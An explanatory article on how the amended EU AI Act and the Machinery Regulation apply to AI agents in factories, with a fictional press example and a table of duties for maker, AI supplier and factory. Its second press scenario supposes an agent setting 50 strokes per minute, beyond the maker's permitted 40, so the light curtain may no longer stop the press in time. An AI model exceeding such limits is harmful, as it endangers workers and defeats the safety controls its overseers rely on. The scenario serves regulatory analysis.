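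### When the AI Act's duties reach a machine

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a machine or a safety component of one, and the law also requires an outside body to assess that machine for health and safety risks.

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic event logging and human oversight among the duties for high-risk AI systems. A system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

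No factory agent was subject to these duties in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for certain stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stand-alone uses include some employment decisions, so an agent that assigned tasks to workers based on their behaviour would probably fall under the earlier date.

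The same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says this should spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment, but that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

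Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers in an uncertain position for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver and the safety representative have no record they could use to find out why. Makers can use AI Act standards in the meantime to show that they comply, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

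*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online explainer, takes the milder view that the protection has moved rather than disappeared. That will be true in 2028 if the Commission meets its deadline. Part of the gap will close earlier, in January 2027, when new forklifts of this kind must store data on their safety decisions. But the Machinery Regulation requires those data only to prove compliance when a national authority asks, and it gives the driver no right to see them. The complaint about records is therefore largely justified.

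### One press, three kinds of agent

In a fictional example, a press's maker permits 20 to 40 strokes per minute. A light curtain stops the press when a hand comes too close, and the maker positioned the curtain based on the stopping time at 40 strokes per minute. An agent changes the press's speed by writing to its PLC.

In the first version, a certified limit in the press's safety system blocks any speed above 40. The agent can spoil parts or wear out the die, but it can't make the light curtain ineffective. This agent is probably not a safety component, because the amended AI Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as automation, performance optimisation and quality control.

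In the second version, nothing outside the agent enforces the limit. The agent sets 50 strokes, and the press takes 0.25 seconds to stop instead of 0.20. In the extra time, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels another 10 centimetres, which may be far enough to reach the die. The Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the supplier calls it a speed optimiser. Enforcing the limit in ordinary PLC code might not change this, because a limit that protects people is itself a safety function and has to be as dependable as any other.

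In the third version, the agent decides whether the press may close while someone is nearby. This is clearly a safety function, and the nine agencies advise against letting a language model make such decisions. If the model counts as self-evolving, an outside body must also assess it.

Some cases will be harder to classify. The new definition of a safety component refers to the safety of "persons or property", so a company might dispute whether it covers an agent that could wreck an expensive die but hurt nobody. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, but these are not binding.

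### Maker, AI supplier and factory

The table divides the duties for the press among the three companies involved.

| Company | Binding in December 2026 | Binding later | Advice from the nine agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press maker | Risk assessment and safe design under the Machinery Directive | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027; logging and oversight by 2 August 2028 if the agent is high-risk | Explain how the product uses AI; let customers switch it off |
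| AI supplier | Documentation for general-purpose models | A maker's duties, if it sells a safety component separately | Disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice |
| Factory | Workplace-safety law; measures to support staff's AI literacy | A maker's duties, if it substantially modifies the press | Human approval, separate log identity, manual fallback, training |

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Vendors must inform companies building on their models about what the models can and can't do. Most freely licensed open models are exempt, and factories often choose these models so that they can keep their data in-house.

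The amended AI Act also requires some AI suppliers to help companies that turn their product into a high-risk system. They must provide technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless they have clearly ruled out high-risk use. But this duty seems not to cover machinery, because its article is neither among those that still apply directly to AI in machines nor among those the Commission has to transfer. The press maker should therefore secure the same help by contract, which CISA recommends anyway.

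Both lists also omit the duties of companies that use high-risk AI, including the duty to assign competent people to oversee it. By August 2028, the law should require the press maker to design the press so that people can supervise a high-risk agent, but these rules won't require the factory to put a trained person in charge of it. That will depend on general workplace-safety law, which requires employers to provide safe equipment and training.

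The AI literacy duty already applies to a factory that uses an ordinary agent, though the law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. The amended text seems to remove this duty for high-risk AI in machinery, even though training matters more there.

A factory that changes a machine can also take on the maker's duties. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that this happens when the maker didn't foresee the change and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under the regulation's definition, the change must also require new protective devices that affect the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The factory must then carry out a full conformity assessment and affix a new CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules.

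Letting an agent choose speeds between 20 and 40 strokes would not normally meet this test. Raising the limit to 50 probably would, if the factory then had to add guarding and adapt the safety controls. The definition covers digital changes as well as physical ones, so changing one number in the controller could be enough.
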